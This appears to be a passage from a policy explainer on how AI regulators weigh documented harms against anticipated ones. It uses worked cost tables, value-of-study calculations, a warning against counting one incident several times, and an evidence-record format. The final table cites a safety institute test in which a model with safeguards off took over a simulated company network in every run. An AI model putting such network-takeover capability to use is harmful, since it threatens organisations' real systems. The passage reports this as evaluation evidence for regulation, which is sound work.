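| Measure | Cost per year | Effect | Worthwhile if B's yearly probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 1,000 | Prevents 30% of A | Anything, even zero |
| Shared defence | 1,000 | Prevents 25% of A and 10% of B | Anything, even zero |
| Safeguard | 1,000 | Halves B's probability | Above 0.002% |
| Ban | 100,000 | Halves B's probability | Above 0.2% |

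The repair and the shared defence would pay for themselves even if A were half as common as the record shows.

People who think documented harm should set priorities would fund both of those measures. They would reject the ban, because the case for it depends on a probability they don't trust, and probably the safeguard too, because it would be useless if B could never happen. People who want to act before harm is documented would add the safeguard. They would support the ban only if tests or a well-supported account of how B could happen put B's probability above 0.2%.

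People who think public worry counts in its own right would ask who bears each risk and whether they agreed to it. If A consists of unfair decisions about tenants who never consented to a screening program, people with this view might put repairing A first even if B's expected loss were much larger. They would be more likely to favour the safeguard against B if A's victims had knowingly accepted the risk and B would affect everyone.

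A regulator can give such concerns an explicit weight. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) scored combinations of policies on three AI harms in the media. They added points for reducing harm and for public support, subtracted points for cost, and varied the weight on each. With equal weights, their search selected only a few cheap and popular policies, but it selected many more when they put more weight on reducing harm. The harm scores came from a language model matched to ordinary people's ratings, so they measure perceived rather than actual reductions. The weights still let readers see how much of a result comes from public support.

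All three groups could agree on the repair and the shared defence, whatever they thought of B. They could also agree to pay for better evidence about B, if it would be worth the price.

### When a study is worth more than acting now

Evidence has value for a decision only if it could change that decision. Someone who accepts the experts' range gains nothing from a study of B before adopting the safeguard, which is worthwhile at both ends of the range. The ban is different. Suppose that the ban is the only available measure against B, and that a regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that B's yearly probability is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 1%. The net gains, in units, are:

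| Decision | If B's probability is 0.01% | If it is 1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban now | −95,000 | +400,000 | −45,500 |
| Never ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study first, ban only if it is 1% | 0 | +400,000 | +40,000 |

A quick study that settled the question would be worth up to 40,000 units. The repair for A would gain about 2,000 units net, and banning now would lose 45,500 on average, so the study is worth more than acting on either risk. The regulator should still make the repair if it can do both.

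Real studies are less conclusive. If this one gave the right answer only 80% of the time, its value would fall to 14,900 units, because it would sometimes lead to a needless ban and sometimes miss the danger. The result also depends on the regulator's starting beliefs. If the regulator gave the higher probability a 1% chance of being correct instead of 10%, even a perfect study would be worth only 4,000 units. At 30%, banning now would gain 53,500 units on average, so the regulator should impose the ban without waiting for the study and lift it if the study is reassuring.

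Nobody can study an anticipated harm by counting past cases, but researchers can test whether a system is capable of something the harm requires. GRADE panels, which write medical guidelines, face a similar problem with promising new treatments, and sometimes recommend using them only in research. Schünemann and colleagues set three conditions for this: the existing evidence can't support a decision, research could greatly reduce the uncertainty, and the research is good value. An AI regulator could likewise allow a system only in a monitored trial. The European Commission expects the AI Act's "regulatory sandboxes", where companies test systems under supervision, to provide some of this evidence.

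### Counting one case once

Any of these methods can give the wrong answer if one piece of evidence is counted several times. Suppose a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice and the story is widely reported. A tracker adds an entry, a poll finds that more people are worried, and a panel of experts raises its estimate of the risk. The regulator then has three sources that seem to agree, but all three are based on the same incident.

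The error can be large. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that such advice is common, and that a case like this is three times as likely to come to light if the advice is common than if it isn't. Counting the case once should raise the 10% to 25%. Counting it three times, as if the sources were independent, raises it to 75%.

The Commission's review shows how easily this could happen. Sexual deepfakes came up both in its consultation and in the OECD's monitor, while concern about mental health chatbots came from a member state and from the consultation. These may be independent signs of a widespread problem, or people may have been responding to the same few news stories. To find out, officials would have to trace each item to its origin:

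1. For a tracker entry, they identify the event behind the news report and merge entries about the same event.
2. For a survey, they compare the interview dates with news coverage, and ask some respondents which cases they had in mind.
3. For a forecast, they ask the experts which cases and tests changed their estimates.
4. They group items that share an origin and count each group once as evidence of how common the harm is.

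Items that share an origin can still add new evidence. The poll is still evidence of how worried people are, and an expert who has read the patient's chat logs has information that the newspaper didn't. The regulator should count what each item adds, but should not count the original story again.

Forecasts can cause another kind of double counting. If an analyst uses A's 10,000 cases to predict 10,000 more next year, the forecast is not a second reason to worry about A. Adding the two figures would make A look twice as harmful per year as it is.

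### A record for each piece of evidence

Tracing is easier if officials record the same facts about every item when it arrives. The table applies a short format to the kidnapping hoax in California and to AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra:

| | Kidnapping hoax | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Callers pretended to have kidnapped a woman's daughter and got $5,400 | The model took over a simulated company network in 12 of 12 runs |
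| To whom? | One mother in California | Nobody; organisations with real networks could be at risk |
| Who says so? | The mother, through news reports that share one origin | AISI, which ran the test |
| What is the link to AI? | Alleged, because the voice sounded like her daughter's | Established for the test, with the model's safeguards off |
| What was the exposure? | Unknown number of similar calls | 12 runs; unknown number of attackers who could obtain such a model |
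| What would change the assessment? | A recording that shows whether the voice was synthetic | Repeated failures against a network with active defenders, or a confirmed attack on a real one |

Giving each kind of evidence a single score for quality would hide the difference between a real loss with an uncertain link to AI and a proven capability that has hurt nobody.

"Unknown" is an acceptable answer in most rows, and it often shows researchers what to measure. It is not acceptable in the last row, because a fear that nothing could refute is a poor basis for a restriction.
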